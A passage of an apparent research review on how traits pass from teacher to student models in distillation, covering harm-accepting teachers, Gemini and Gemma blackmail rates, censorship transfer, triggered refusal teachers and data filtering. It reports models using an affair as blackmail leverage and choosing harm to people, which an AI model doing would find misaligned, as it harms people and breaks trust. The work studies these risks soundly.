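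The table also shows that distillation on these questions raised harm avoidance even when the teacher was unmodified, and that students of the harm-accepting teacher gained less. Granite and Ministral avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before. Comparing only their scores before and after would wrongly suggest that this teacher had made them more cautious, so they also need to be compared with students of the unmodified teacher.

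The gaps of 27.7 and 23.5 points are higher than in the repeat runs. Tang and Yen repeated the training twice with other random seeds and got gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The averages over all three runs are about 23 and 20 points. But in every run, the gap had the same direction and was far too large to be due to the choice of test scenarios.

#### Weaker transfer from Mistral

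Tang and Yen's teachers built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B differed by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers. Their students differed much less, by 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. The slightly smaller difference between the Mistral teachers can't explain such a large drop.

There is little sign that sharing a developer with the teachers helped or hindered the transfer. The odds of avoiding harm were 1.7 times as high after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher as from the harm-accepting one for Ministral, which comes from the same developer as the teachers, and 1.8 times as high for Qwen2.5-7B. Measured by score, Ministral learned less of the trait than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it rarely avoided harm to begin with, so its score had little room to fall.

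#### Refusals and other measures

Tang and Yen also tested whether the students complied with harmful requests from two benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. They found no consistent effect of the teacher, and conclude that distillation passes on the targeted disposition more reliably than safe behaviour in general. But their Qwen teachers also hardly differed from each other in how often they refused. The table gives the harm-avoiding version's score minus the harm-accepting version's, in percentage points, for the teachers and for each pair of students.

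| Measure | Qwen3-32B teachers | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids harm to people | +31.4 | +27.7 | +15.2 | +23.5 |
| Accepts harm to property only | −10.8 | −9.9 | −3.9 | −11.0 |
| Complies with HarmBench requests | −0.5 | +1.5 | −9.5 | −1.5 |
| Complies with SORRY-Bench requests | +0.7 | −1.4 | −6.4 | +0.9 |

For Qwen2.5-7B and Granite, the students differ wherever their teachers do, and hardly at all elsewhere. The harm-avoiding teacher was also more reluctant to accept damage to property when no one was at risk, an unwanted side effect that its students acquired. The refusal results are therefore compatible with students faithfully copying a teacher that had learned caution in business decisions but nothing new about refusing. A fair test of whether refusals transfer would need teachers that differ in their refusals. Ministral fits this pattern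 less well, because its students did differ somewhat in refusals.

#### Transfer without the teacher's text

In on-policy distillation, where the teachers only scored the students' own answers, the average gap was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. The gap was about a third of the average with written answers for Qwen and about half for Granite, though the comparison is rough because Tang and Yen did not tune the settings for on-policy distillation.

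For Qwen2.5-7B, only the harm-accepting teacher had a clear effect. The student measured 35.8% when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's scores and 35.5% when trained on the unmodified teacher's. A trait may therefore be easier to pass on in one direction than the other, which comparing only the two modified teachers would not show.

### What a control teacher must have in common with the trait teacher

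A control teacher should differ from the trait teacher only in the trait. An unmodified model doesn't quite qualify, because the trait teacher has also had extra training in a particular format, which could change its behaviour whatever the content.

In a pilot study, Tang and Yen found that most of the apparent effect of a trained trait came from the training format. They trained a teacher to agree or disagree with statements about personality, and its rate of accepting harm rose by 26 points when it answered directly and by 10 when it reasoned first. They then trained a control teacher in the same format on statements unrelated to safety or personality. Its rate rose by 18 and 6 points, or 68% and 59% of the original effect.

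The main experiment used a different format and a new control teacher, which was trained on neutral habits such as recording distances in metres instead of feet. This teacher avoided harm 48.6% of the time, close to the unmodified model's 50.6%, so the new format seems to have had little effect. However, no students were trained on this teacher's answers. Comparing the students of the two modified teachers doesn't require such a control, because both teachers had learned from the same scenarios in the same format. But differences between either group and the unmodified teacher's students could still be partly due to the format.

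### Which words carry the trait

If both teachers answer a question correctly, the trait must lie in how they write the answer. To locate it, Tang and Yen used divergence tokens, a concept from research on number sequences. At each position in an answer, they gave both teachers the text so far and recorded each teacher's most probable next token. A token in the answer is a divergence token if it was the most probable one for the teacher that wrote the answer but not for the other teacher.

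About 2% of the tokens met this definition, and the most frequent were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting symbols. Tang and Yen trained new students on the same answers but left these tokens out of the training objective, so the students saw them but did not learn to predict them. For comparison, they left out the same number of other tokens, chosen at random. The table gives the resulting gaps in harm avoidance, in percentage points.

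| Student | Nothing left out | Random tokens left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

A small share of the text therefore carries a disproportionate share of the trait, at least for Granite, whose 9.5-point gap is well below the smallest that Tang and Yen obtained for it with any seed. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less certain, because changing only the random seed had already produced gaps as low as 18.7 points. Both remaining gaps are statistically significant, so the other 98% of the text must carry some of the trait too.

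Some divergence tokens may come from how the researchers created the trait. The words that most distinguish the harm-accepting teacher include "spread", "round", "how" and "highlights". In its training scenarios, it learned to treat "spread harm" as lighter, to "round the risk down", to point to "how often" people used it and to "highlight" a rival tool's risks. The harm-avoiding teacher's most distinctive words include "hold" and "alone", which both recur in the continuations it learned. A teacher that became cautious through ordinary training might have a less distinctive vocabulary, and so might pass on less of its caution.

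In a related experiment with number sequences, Dong and colleagues left out the first token in each sequence where the trait teacher departed from the unmodified model. This lowered the adjusted preference score by 45% with 10,000 examples but by only 16% with 60,000. Removing the first difference therefore became less effective as the dataset grew, but any later differences remained, so the result doesn't show that divergence tokens become unimportant in large datasets.

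#### Rewriting the answers

Another way to remove a teacher's word choices is to have a different model paraphrase its answers. Tang and Yen used each of their three original student models as a rewriter, then trained all three students on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting teacher. One reason may be that the paraphrases were quite close to the originals. When Qwen2.5-7B was the rewriter, more than 90% of the words at divergence positions still appeared in the new text, and about two-thirds of the words were divergence tokens there as well.

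The rewriter also affected the student's traits, sometimes more than the teacher did. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from the unmodified teacher's answers, its harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points if Ministral had rewritten them and rose by 18.6 if Granite had. This 33-point difference is larger than any gap between the two modified teachers' students. Granite itself avoided harm less often than Qwen2.5-7B did, so the student didn't simply copy the rewriter. Anyone inferring a student's teacher from its traits should therefore consider whether another model processed the data.

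#### Later safety training

Developers usually train a distilled model further before releasing it, which might erase what it learned from its teacher. Tang and Yen tested this with preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Training on general safety data raised harm avoidance in students of both the harm-accepting and the unmodified teacher. The gap between the two groups of students fell only from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. The teacher's influence can therefore survive moderate later training, though a developer's full post-training is far more extensive than the 5,000 preference pairs used here.

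### What one trait says about a whole profile

Students can acquire a way of reasoning as well as simpler traits, such as favourite animals and caution about injuries. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used as the teacher a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised choices that broke a rule. Students trained on its reasoning and answers also became motivated reasoners, whether they were Gemma 4 12B, another copy of Qwen3.5-9B or a Llama model that had previously learned from DeepSeek-R1.

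For the Qwen students, the control teacher was the original Qwen3.5-9B. Each teacher supplied three datasets: dilemmas in which either option was allowed, dilemmas in which a rule required the safe option, and a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with the rule. Koghuashvili reports that the trait can transfer even from data in which no answer would break a rule. The trait isn't quite as hidden in this data as a preference is in a list of numbers, because a student can learn to argue for gambling by reading arguments for it. But developers often distill models on a teacher's reasoning, so the experiment is closer to ordinary practice.

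These experiments show that a teacher can give a student a trait it would not otherwise have, sometimes across families and without any mention of the trait. It is harder to judge how much of a teacher's full trait profile passes on, because traits in the same teacher don't transfer independently. When Dong and colleagues gave a teacher both a favourite animal and a favourite plant, the preference that came first in the prompt passed on more strongly, and the other appeared only with more data. A natural profile consists of many small differences from the average, and the weaker ones may not appear in the student at all.

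Inducing one trait can also change others, as Hunter and colleagues' measurements show. These side effects are hard to predict. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, published in November 2026 by the pseudonymous researcher megasilverfist, reports the results of a contest to forecast how training a model to have more or less of one trait would affect 23 others. None of the 16 entries had an average rank correlation above .36 with the results, although the data would have allowed about .85. The experiment used direct fine-tuning, but there is little reason to expect distillation to be more predictable. If a student has changed on several traits, researchers can't assume that the teacher had all of them.

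One strong trait can dominate a profile correlation and hide differences on the other traits. Suppose researchers induce the first of five traits in a teacher, whose centred profile is then +2.0, +0.2, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.2. The student's is +1.5, −0.2, +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2. The two profiles correlate at .86, even though the student's scores on the other four traits are the teacher's with the signs reversed, a correlation of −1. Researchers who want to know whether the rest of the profile passes on should leave the induced trait out of the correlation.

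The control-teacher design can't show whether students inherit a teacher's original traits, because the control teacher and the trait teacher share almost all of them. Subtracting one student's score from the other's removes the effect of anything both teachers pass on. In Tang and Yen's experiment, the unmodified Qwen teacher's students avoided harm 10 to 21 points more often than they had before distillation. They may have learned this from the teacher, which avoided harm about half the time, or practice in step-by-step reasoning may have made them more careful. Separating these explanations requires comparing teachers whose traits differ naturally. Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that some traits a teacher already had can pass to its student.

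## Students of teachers with traits of their own

Researchers can test whether a teacher's own traits pass to its students by training copies of one student on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. Any difference between the copies then comes from the answers or from random variation between runs. Engels and Nanda ran such an experiment at Google DeepMind and reported it in June 2026.

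### Four sets of answers to the same prompts

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, seems to form much of Gemini's character. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers applied only this stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks, the resulting models scored much like the released ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other model families.

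Engels and Nanda chose three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after supervised fine-tuning, and used an LLM judge to score each of them:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The model summarises documents dated 2026, and the score is the percentage of responses that express such doubt, either in the reasoning or in the answer.
- Blackmail comes from a contrived scenario in which the model handles a company's email and learns of an affair that it could use as leverage. The score is the percentage of runs in which it does so.
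- Negative emotion is how much distress the model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Engels and Nanda took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show these traits. Each prompt came with an answer written by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1. They collected three more answers to each prompt, one each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model separately on each of the four sets of answers.

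Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with any of the other three sets of answers. The base model and the prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have caused the difference. Subliminal learning in its usual form is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

However, the students were less confused about the date than their teachers and more likely to blackmail. Engels and Nanda suggest that these prompts may pass on only some of a teacher's traits.

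A model can also score low on blackmail because it never noticed the opportunity. Olmo almost never noticed it, so its score is weak evidence about its character. The Flash student trained on Olmo's original answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other Flash students. But it was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice, so noticing less often doesn't fully explain its low score.

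Negative emotion depended on the prompts instead. It was lower after training on Olmo's prompts than on Gemini's usual fine-tuning data, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference. Pretraining seems to matter too, because Olmo's base model was less negative than Gemini's after training on Olmo's data. Engels and Nanda did not establish what in Gemini's usual data causes the trait. It could be answers that express frustration, or a lack of examples showing how to respond to repeated criticism.

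Date confusion may also not be very distinctive of Gemini. A commenter on Google DeepMind's study ran a quick test on two Gemma models, Google's open counterparts to Gemini, and found that they doubted the date only a little more than a Qwen model did. Date confusion alone would therefore be weak evidence that a model had learned from Gemini, though this doesn't affect the comparison between students.

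### Mixing the answers

Engels and Nanda trained more students on mixtures of Gemini's answers and Olmo's original ones to find out which answers carry the traits. When they chose at random which prompts got Gemini's answer, date confusion rose roughly linearly with Gemini's share. Blackmail rose faster at first, so a small share of Gemini's answers produced much of it, though these results were noisier.

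They then picked out particular groups of prompts. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and in 540 cases one of the two involved role-play. For date confusion they varied the answers to the date prompts, and for blackmail the answers to the role-play prompts. The outcome was the same for both traits:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
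|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Left out | Olmo's | Absent |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Left out | Gemini's | Present |

In the last two rows, replacing Gemini's answers to 5–7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Deleting the examples most closely connected with an unwanted trait may therefore do very little to remove it, whereas giving those prompts better answers can work.

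Engels and Nanda think role-play prompts affect blackmail because Gemini blackmails out of a readiness to play along with fictional scenarios, and a student that picks up this readiness also picks up the blackmail. But many other groups of answers affected blackmail too. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, on which Gemini or Olmo had refused, noticeably increased blackmail, although these answers were less than 1% of the data.

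Engels and Nanda doubt that Gemini's answers teach the student a single hidden quality, a "Gemini-ness" that brings all the traits with it, because the three traits behaved so differently. Replacing Gemini's answers to the role-play prompts removed blackmail but affected date confusion no more than expected from replacing the same number of answers at random. This would be unlikely if both traits came from a single quality. Negative emotion is weaker evidence against the idea, since a Gemini-like student might express distress only after training on certain prompts.

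### The same experiment with open models

An independent researcher later repeated parts of the study with open models, using 20,000 prompts with the same mix of subjects as Olmo's fine-tuning data. The researcher paired each teacher with a student from a different model family and trained the student with LoRA instead of changing all its weights.

For negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was the base model of Qwen3.5-9B. The researcher used an LLM judge to remove every answer with even slight negative emotion, about 1,000 of the 20,000. In the test, a judge scored the most negative passage in each of the student's replies from 0 to 10. The student averaged 0.68, well below its teacher but above a control student that had learned from Llama 3.1 70B. It was also more negative than the control per character of text, so longer replies don't explain the gap. Removing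 twice as many answers lowered the average only to 0.63.

The Qwen student might have learned to identify as Gemma and then behaved in the way it associated with Gemma. This is plausible because base models pick up a teacher's identity from ordinary answers. According to *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter base model of OLMo 3 called itself GPT 70.5% of the time after training on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 45.5% after training on answers written by people.

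To test this explanation, the researcher removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, and trained the student again. The new student no longer identified as Gemma but was just as negative, so the negativity did not depend on identifying as Gemma. The student may still have learned to act like some other easily upset character.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. One student, the Qwen base model, stayed at a blackmail rate of 0–1%. The other, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been through post-training, rose from 4.7% to 25.8%, and three training runs gave rates between 21% and 31%. It isn't clear why the two students differ. Both engaged with the scenario and used the email tool inconsistently, so a difference in basic competence doesn't seem to fully explain the gap.

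Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training whatever the training answers contain, so it could have caused some of Nemotron's increase. But when the researcher replaced Gemma's answers to the 844 role-play prompts with answers from the Qwen3.5-9B chat model, which rarely blackmails, Nemotron's blackmail rate was only 8.7%. About four-fifths of the increase disappeared, although 96% of the data stayed the same. Deleting those prompts instead left the rate at 26.2%. This closely matches what Engels and Nanda found with Gemini.

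The replication did not cover date confusion. In a small test, the researcher did not find the trait in any of eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models, but three newer Gemini models also showed none of it, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

### Conflicting results on negative emotion

The two studies disagree about whether students pick up their teacher's negative emotion. Both used prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The choice of teachers is a more likely reason. The replication compared Gemma 3 27B, chosen because it is one of the most negative models known, with a Llama model. In the other study, Gemini 3.1 Pro may have differed less from Kimi and GLM, which would have left less of a difference for their students to pick up.

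The students also differ. Engels and Nanda's comparison with Olmo suggests that the Gemini base model is itself prone to negative emotion after fine-tuning. If so, its students may express some distress whatever they learn from, and a modest effect of the teacher would be harder to see. The Qwen base model might have less of this tendency, and a high learning rate may have strengthened the influence of the answers it was trained on.

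The effect in the replication is also small. The average score was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most replies showed no negative emotion, and most of the rest scored between 1 and 4. The researcher averaged over five training runs, each tested five times, and a smaller test could miss a difference of this size.

So the results may be compatible. Prompts could have a large effect on negative emotion, while teachers have a small effect that shows up only if the teacher is extreme. Training both base models on answers from both Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scoring all four students the same way, would show whether the teacher or the student accounts for the disagreement.

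### Whether political censorship passes on

Chinese developers' models often refuse questions about subjects such as Tiananmen, or repeat official claims. Censorship is a useful trait for studying distillation because the difference between teachers is large and easy to test. Censorship also matters to companies that want to distill cheap Chinese models into their own.

In the replication with open models, the teacher was the Qwen3.5-9B chat model, which denied about 44% of the documented facts covered by a set of politically sensitive questions. The student, the Llama 3.2 3B base model, denied about 1% of these facts before training and about 35% after training on Qwen's answers. The researcher had removed every answer related to sensitive Chinese subjects, only four of the 20,000, so the denials must have come from the rest of the data. Answers about politics in general may have caused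 them.

The researcher also added 660 prompts about China to the training data. The student's denials rose to 48% when Qwen answered these prompts and fell to about 5% when Gemma 3 did, so adding good answers again worked where deletion had not.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, reached the opposite conclusion. They work for CTGT, which sells its own models, and the post reporting the study also promotes those models as accurate and inexpensive. CTGT therefore has a commercial interest in showing that distillation from a Chinese model is safe, although it has published its prompts, evaluation code and models for others to check.

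Their teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash and their main student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained the student on financial reasoning and then tested it on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a subject that is sensitive in China with a similar one elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four LLM judges from different developers scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The matched gap is the score on the Chinese subject minus the score on the other one, so it doesn't count a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. These are the results for the 76 pairs on core political subjects:

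| Model | Chinese subjects | Matched subjects | Average matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| Student trained on its own corrected answers | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |
| Student trained on DeepSeek's answers | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The student that learned from DeepSeek was no more censored than before, or than the student that learned from its own corrected answers. The second comparison controls for the effect of training on finance. But the CTGT study differs from the positive one in nearly every other respect:

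| | CTGT | Replication with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Student | GPT-OSS-120B, already an assistant | Llama 3.2 3B, a base model |
| Training data | Fewer than 200 examples, on finance | About 20,000 examples, on many subjects |
| Measure | Censorship of Chinese subjects compared with similar ones | Share of documented facts denied |

The small amount of data alone could explain CTGT's null result. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, and a Gemma student ranked GPT first after learning from 100,000 examples, more than 500 times as many as CTGT used. They warn that using a student from another family may weaken the transfer of unwanted traits but isn't a reliable safeguard.

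The student's earlier training probably matters too. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-120B in how to answer political questions, and training on a small set of finance problems would do little to change that. A base model has no settled way of answering as an assistant, so its teacher has much more influence.

The replication's measure has weaknesses too. A base model often fails to answer questions properly, so the rise from 1% to 35% includes any effect of simply learning to answer. A small model may also deny facts because it doesn't know them. Matched questions about other countries, like those in the CTGT study, would help show how much of the increase is specific to China.

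*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that DeepSeek R1's censorship appears across languages and in models distilled from it, which supports the view that censorship can pass to students in at least some forms of distillation. But a trait that appears only under specific conditions may be hard to learn from text in which those conditions never occur. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers built teachers that refused almost every request containing a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, but those trained on the teachers' output probabilities could inherit substantially more.

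CTGT's result is therefore good evidence about training a finished assistant on a small finance dataset, which is a common way for companies to use distillation. It doesn't show that censorship doesn't transfer when a developer trains a base model on tens of thousands of general answers from a Chinese model.

### Why removing examples often fails

Deleting examples of a trait did not stop its transfer in either the Gemini study or the replication. Rosser and Lee (2026) tested deletion more broadly in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They started with a version of Olmo 3 7B that had finished pretraining, including a late phase with reasoning and instruction data. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples from Olmo's data and measured seven behaviours, such as presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions and telling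 users that their feelings are valid.

For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the training examples by their likely influence, using several methods ranging from an LLM judge to estimates based on the model's gradients. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. In most cases, this worked no better than deleting the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined a word such as "feelings" with "valid", but deleting the top 10% did not stop the model from saying that feelings are valid.

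Deleting highly ranked examples can work when a trait comes from a distinct part of the data. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Deleting the 6,000 examples that the LLM judge ranked highest reduced this to zero, while deleting 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%. The ranking methods were therefore not simply bad at finding relevant examples.

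The traits seem to come from throughout Olmo's ordinary data. Training on coding problems alone still produced most of the behaviours, including favouring China's government. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which didn't appear after training on code and became less common when specific examples were deleted.

A calculation shows how a trait can survive deletion but not replacement. Suppose that each of Gemini's answers to the 734 date prompts pushes a student 20 units towards date confusion, and that each of its other 9,266 answers pushes it 1 unit. Olmo's answers push equally far in the opposite direction. The student has the trait if the total is positive.

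| Date prompts | Other prompts | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | 14,680 + 9,266 = +23,946 |
| Left out | Gemini's answers | +9,266 |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | −14,680 + 9,266 = −5,414 |
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | 14,680 − 9,266 = +5,414 |
| Left out | Olmo's answers | −9,266 |

These invented numbers reproduce the pattern that Engels and Nanda found. Deleting the date prompts removes their push towards the trait, but the other answers still push the student towards it. Replacing the answers to the date prompts also adds a push in the opposite direction. A filter that looks for doubts about the date will miss the other 9,266 answers, because each contributes very little and may have nothing to do with dates.

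It is less clear what the small pushes consist of. They could be mild versions of the trait that a judge overlooks. In the replication, a stricter filter for negative emotion mostly caught borderline answers and hardly reduced the transfer, so these versions would have to be very faint.

Rosser and Lee favour another explanation, that the behaviours already belong to the assistant characters a model picks up before fine-tuning, so almost any examples of an assistant at work would bring them out. Before fine-tuning, only 14.5% of the model's answers were even partly usable as an assistant's, compared with 49% afterwards. Among usable answers alone, much of the difference between the two versions disappeared for most behaviours. When they repeated part of the experiment with an earlier version of Olmo that had seen less assistant-like text, deletion was somewhat more effective, which fits this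 explanation.

A base model takes on a good deal of character just by being trained as an assistant, regardless of who wrote the training answers. Studies of inheritance that use base models as students can therefore mistake this change for traits inherited from the teacher. The Llama-taught control in the replication is valuable because it went through the same change.

### The persona selection model

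In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic give a general account of how training on one thing can change a model's character in other ways. They argue that a language model learns in pretraining to imitate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one kind of persona, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Much of a chatbot's behaviour should therefore follow from the Assistant's traits.

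More formally, a pretrained model has a probability distribution over possible personas for the Assistant. Each training example, with prompt *x* and answer *y*, raises the probability of personas that would give that answer and lowers the probability of those that wouldn't. For two personas A and B, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(*y* | *x*, A) / P(*y* | *x*, B).

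For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. The link is that someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious. If the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, the same answers don't suggest malice, and training on them no longer has this broad effect. Marks and colleagues also cite research that found a feature inside GPT-4o that is active on quotes from morally questionable characters and controls much of the harmful behaviour that such training causes.

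Under this model, a teacher's answers in distillation are evidence about who is speaking. This would explain how a Llama student can learn to deny facts about China from answers that never mention them. Qwen's ordinary answers may be slightly more likely to come from an assistant that follows official Chinese positions than from one that doesn't, and even slight evidence adds up over 20,000 answers.

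The calculation about date prompts shows how little evidence is needed from each answer. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the pushes can represent changes in the log odds. If one unit is 0.001, each ordinary answer is only 0.1% more probable from an assistant that doubts the date than from one that doesn't. If the odds start even, the 9,266 answers that remain after deletion would still favour the doubting assistant by more than 10,000 to 1.

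But any process in which small influences add up would give the same result, including one in which the student learns each trait separately, so the success of this calculation isn't specific evidence for personas. Engels and Nanda likewise say their results don't settle whether personas or simpler generalisation from mild examples is responsible.

The random mixtures provide a more specific test. With only two personas and the same numbers, a student trained on 40% Gemini answers should almost never doubt the date, and one trained on 60% should almost always doubt it. Instead, date confusion rose nearly in a straight line with the share of Gemini answers. This rules out only the two-persona version, because a distribution over many personas that doubt the date to different degrees could also produce a gradual rise. Engels and Nanda count the smooth rise as mild evidence for persona-based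 explanations because it shows that the trait doesn't depend on a few decisive examples, but the rise fits direct learning of the trait just as well.

#### Traits that transfer separately

The Gemini experiment counts against the idea that distillation copies a teacher's whole persona, because the teacher's distinctive traits did not all appear together in the student. The teacher's answers passed on date confusion and blackmail but had no clear effect on negative emotion, and replacing some of the answers removed one trait without the other.

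A student that shows different traits in different contexts doesn't contradict the persona selection model. *The Persona Selection Model* explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is a single, coherent persona that stays the same in every context. Training leaves a distribution of personas, and the prompt narrows it further. A student could have learned to adopt a persona that plays along with fiction in the blackmail scenario, and a fairly calm one when a user criticises its answers.

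This flexibility lets the persona model fit almost any pattern of transfer after the fact. Traits that transfer together can be attributed to one persona, and traits that transfer separately can be attributed to a distribution containing personas with different combinations. The model is informative only if it predicts which traits will transfer together. One prediction is that these will be traits that often occur together in characters from the student's pretraining data. Engels and Nanda's link between role-play and blackmail is the kind of connection the model might have predicted, but they noticed the importance of role-play only while examining the results for different parts of the data.

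A second prediction is that a student should more easily take on a persona it already knows from pretraining. Research on identity provides some support. Every base model tested except Pythia, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT, called itself GPT significantly more often after training on GPT-4o's answers than after training on human answers. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* also found that only the more recent base models picked up Claude's identity from Claude's answers. The prediction remains to be tested for traits such as caution or negative emotion. Researchers could train several base models of similar size but different ages on one teacher's answers and compare how much each trait changes.

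Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. They expect that longer post-training may teach models behaviour that doesn't come from any persona, which would make a student model's character harder to predict from the characters it learned in pretraining.

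## Likeness among released models and how to trace its cause

In distillation experiments, researchers train the students themselves, so they know which model was the teacher. Developers of released models seldom disclose all their training data, so researchers studying those models usually have to infer the teacher from the models' behavior. Some developers have a commercial interest in identifying the teacher, because they forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs.

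Most of the evidence on whether likeness between models reveals descent concerns writing style, word choice or tool use rather than personality traits. It can't show that character passes from one model to another, but it does show how reliable likeness is as a sign of descent. Anyone comparing trait profiles faces the same difficulties.

Two released models can be alike for at least five reasons. One may have learned from the other's outputs, or both from the same teacher. They may have started from the same weights. They may have trained on largely the same data, or their developers may have had the same aims, such as politeness. The test may also make them look alike, for instance because every model that completes a task has to take the same steps.

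### Tool use in 18 models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, tried to remove the likeness that arises because a task requires the same actions of every model. They gave 18 models from eight developers customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, in which the model can call tools to look up or change records. To cancel a flight, every model has to call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the reservation first. For each task, the researchers treated a tool as mandatory if every successful model used it, and left it out of the comparison. Including the mandatory tools would have raised agreement between models from different developers by about 12 percentage points.

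The similarity measure averages three scores: how often two models make the same choice about optional tools, how similar their habits are (such as checking a record after changing it), and how similarly they feed the result of one tool into the next.

On 50 randomly chosen tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similarity of 87.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had 86.7%. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 81.1%. The family effect of 5.9 points is therefore based on two pairs from the same developer and one pair from different developers. The effect is also not much larger than the measure's instability, because the same two Claude models scored 83.0% in the study's main comparison, 4.2 points lower than on these tasks.

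Kimi K2 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its thinking version, which reasons before it answers, was 82.7% similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost as similar as Claude Opus 4.1 was. On two of the three scores, Kimi was closer to Sonnet than Opus was. Kimi also wrote like Claude, with exclamations such as "Excellent!" and "Perfect!" that GPT-5 didn't use.

However, the score for the use of earlier results means little. Yang and colleagues describe each run by three numbers: the share of calls that reuse an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of results that feed several later calls. They then compare these numbers using cosine similarity, which has the same formula as congruence. The chain length can be 2 or 3, while the shares can't exceed 1, so the similarity depends mostly on the length. For example, runs described by (0.5, 3, 0.2) and (0.8,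 2, 0.6) differ on every number but have a similarity of 96%. Kimi's 94.7% against Opus's 93.7% is therefore weak evidence.

The score for optional tools is more informative, but it depends on the task's outcome. When both models succeeded, Kimi agreed with Claude on 66% of the optional tools and with GPT-5 on 14%. When both failed, it agreed with GPT-5 on 39% and with Claude on 36%. The non-thinking version of Kimi K2 was no closer to Claude in its tool use than GPT-4.1 was, but its wording was still closer to Claude's than that of any model from another developer.

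Yang and colleagues also found that Kimi resembles Claude more than GPT-5, and they take this as confirmation that Kimi inherited its habits from Claude. But the resemblance doesn't show which model influenced the other, and GPT-5 is only one alternative to Claude. Similar training data or a similar idea of good customer service could produce the same result. Any model the researchers chose as the reference would also have had a closest match among the others.

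### A student compared with a model that did not teach it

To test their measures on a known case, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing such tasks. They then measured how much more similar the student had become to Claude and to DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the fine-tuning. The scores run from 0 to 1, except for wording, which an LLM judge rated from 1 to 5.

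| Measure | Change in similarity to Claude | Change in similarity to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| Order of actions | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| Use of earlier results | +0.27 | +0.16 |
| Average of these three | +0.13 | −0.05 |
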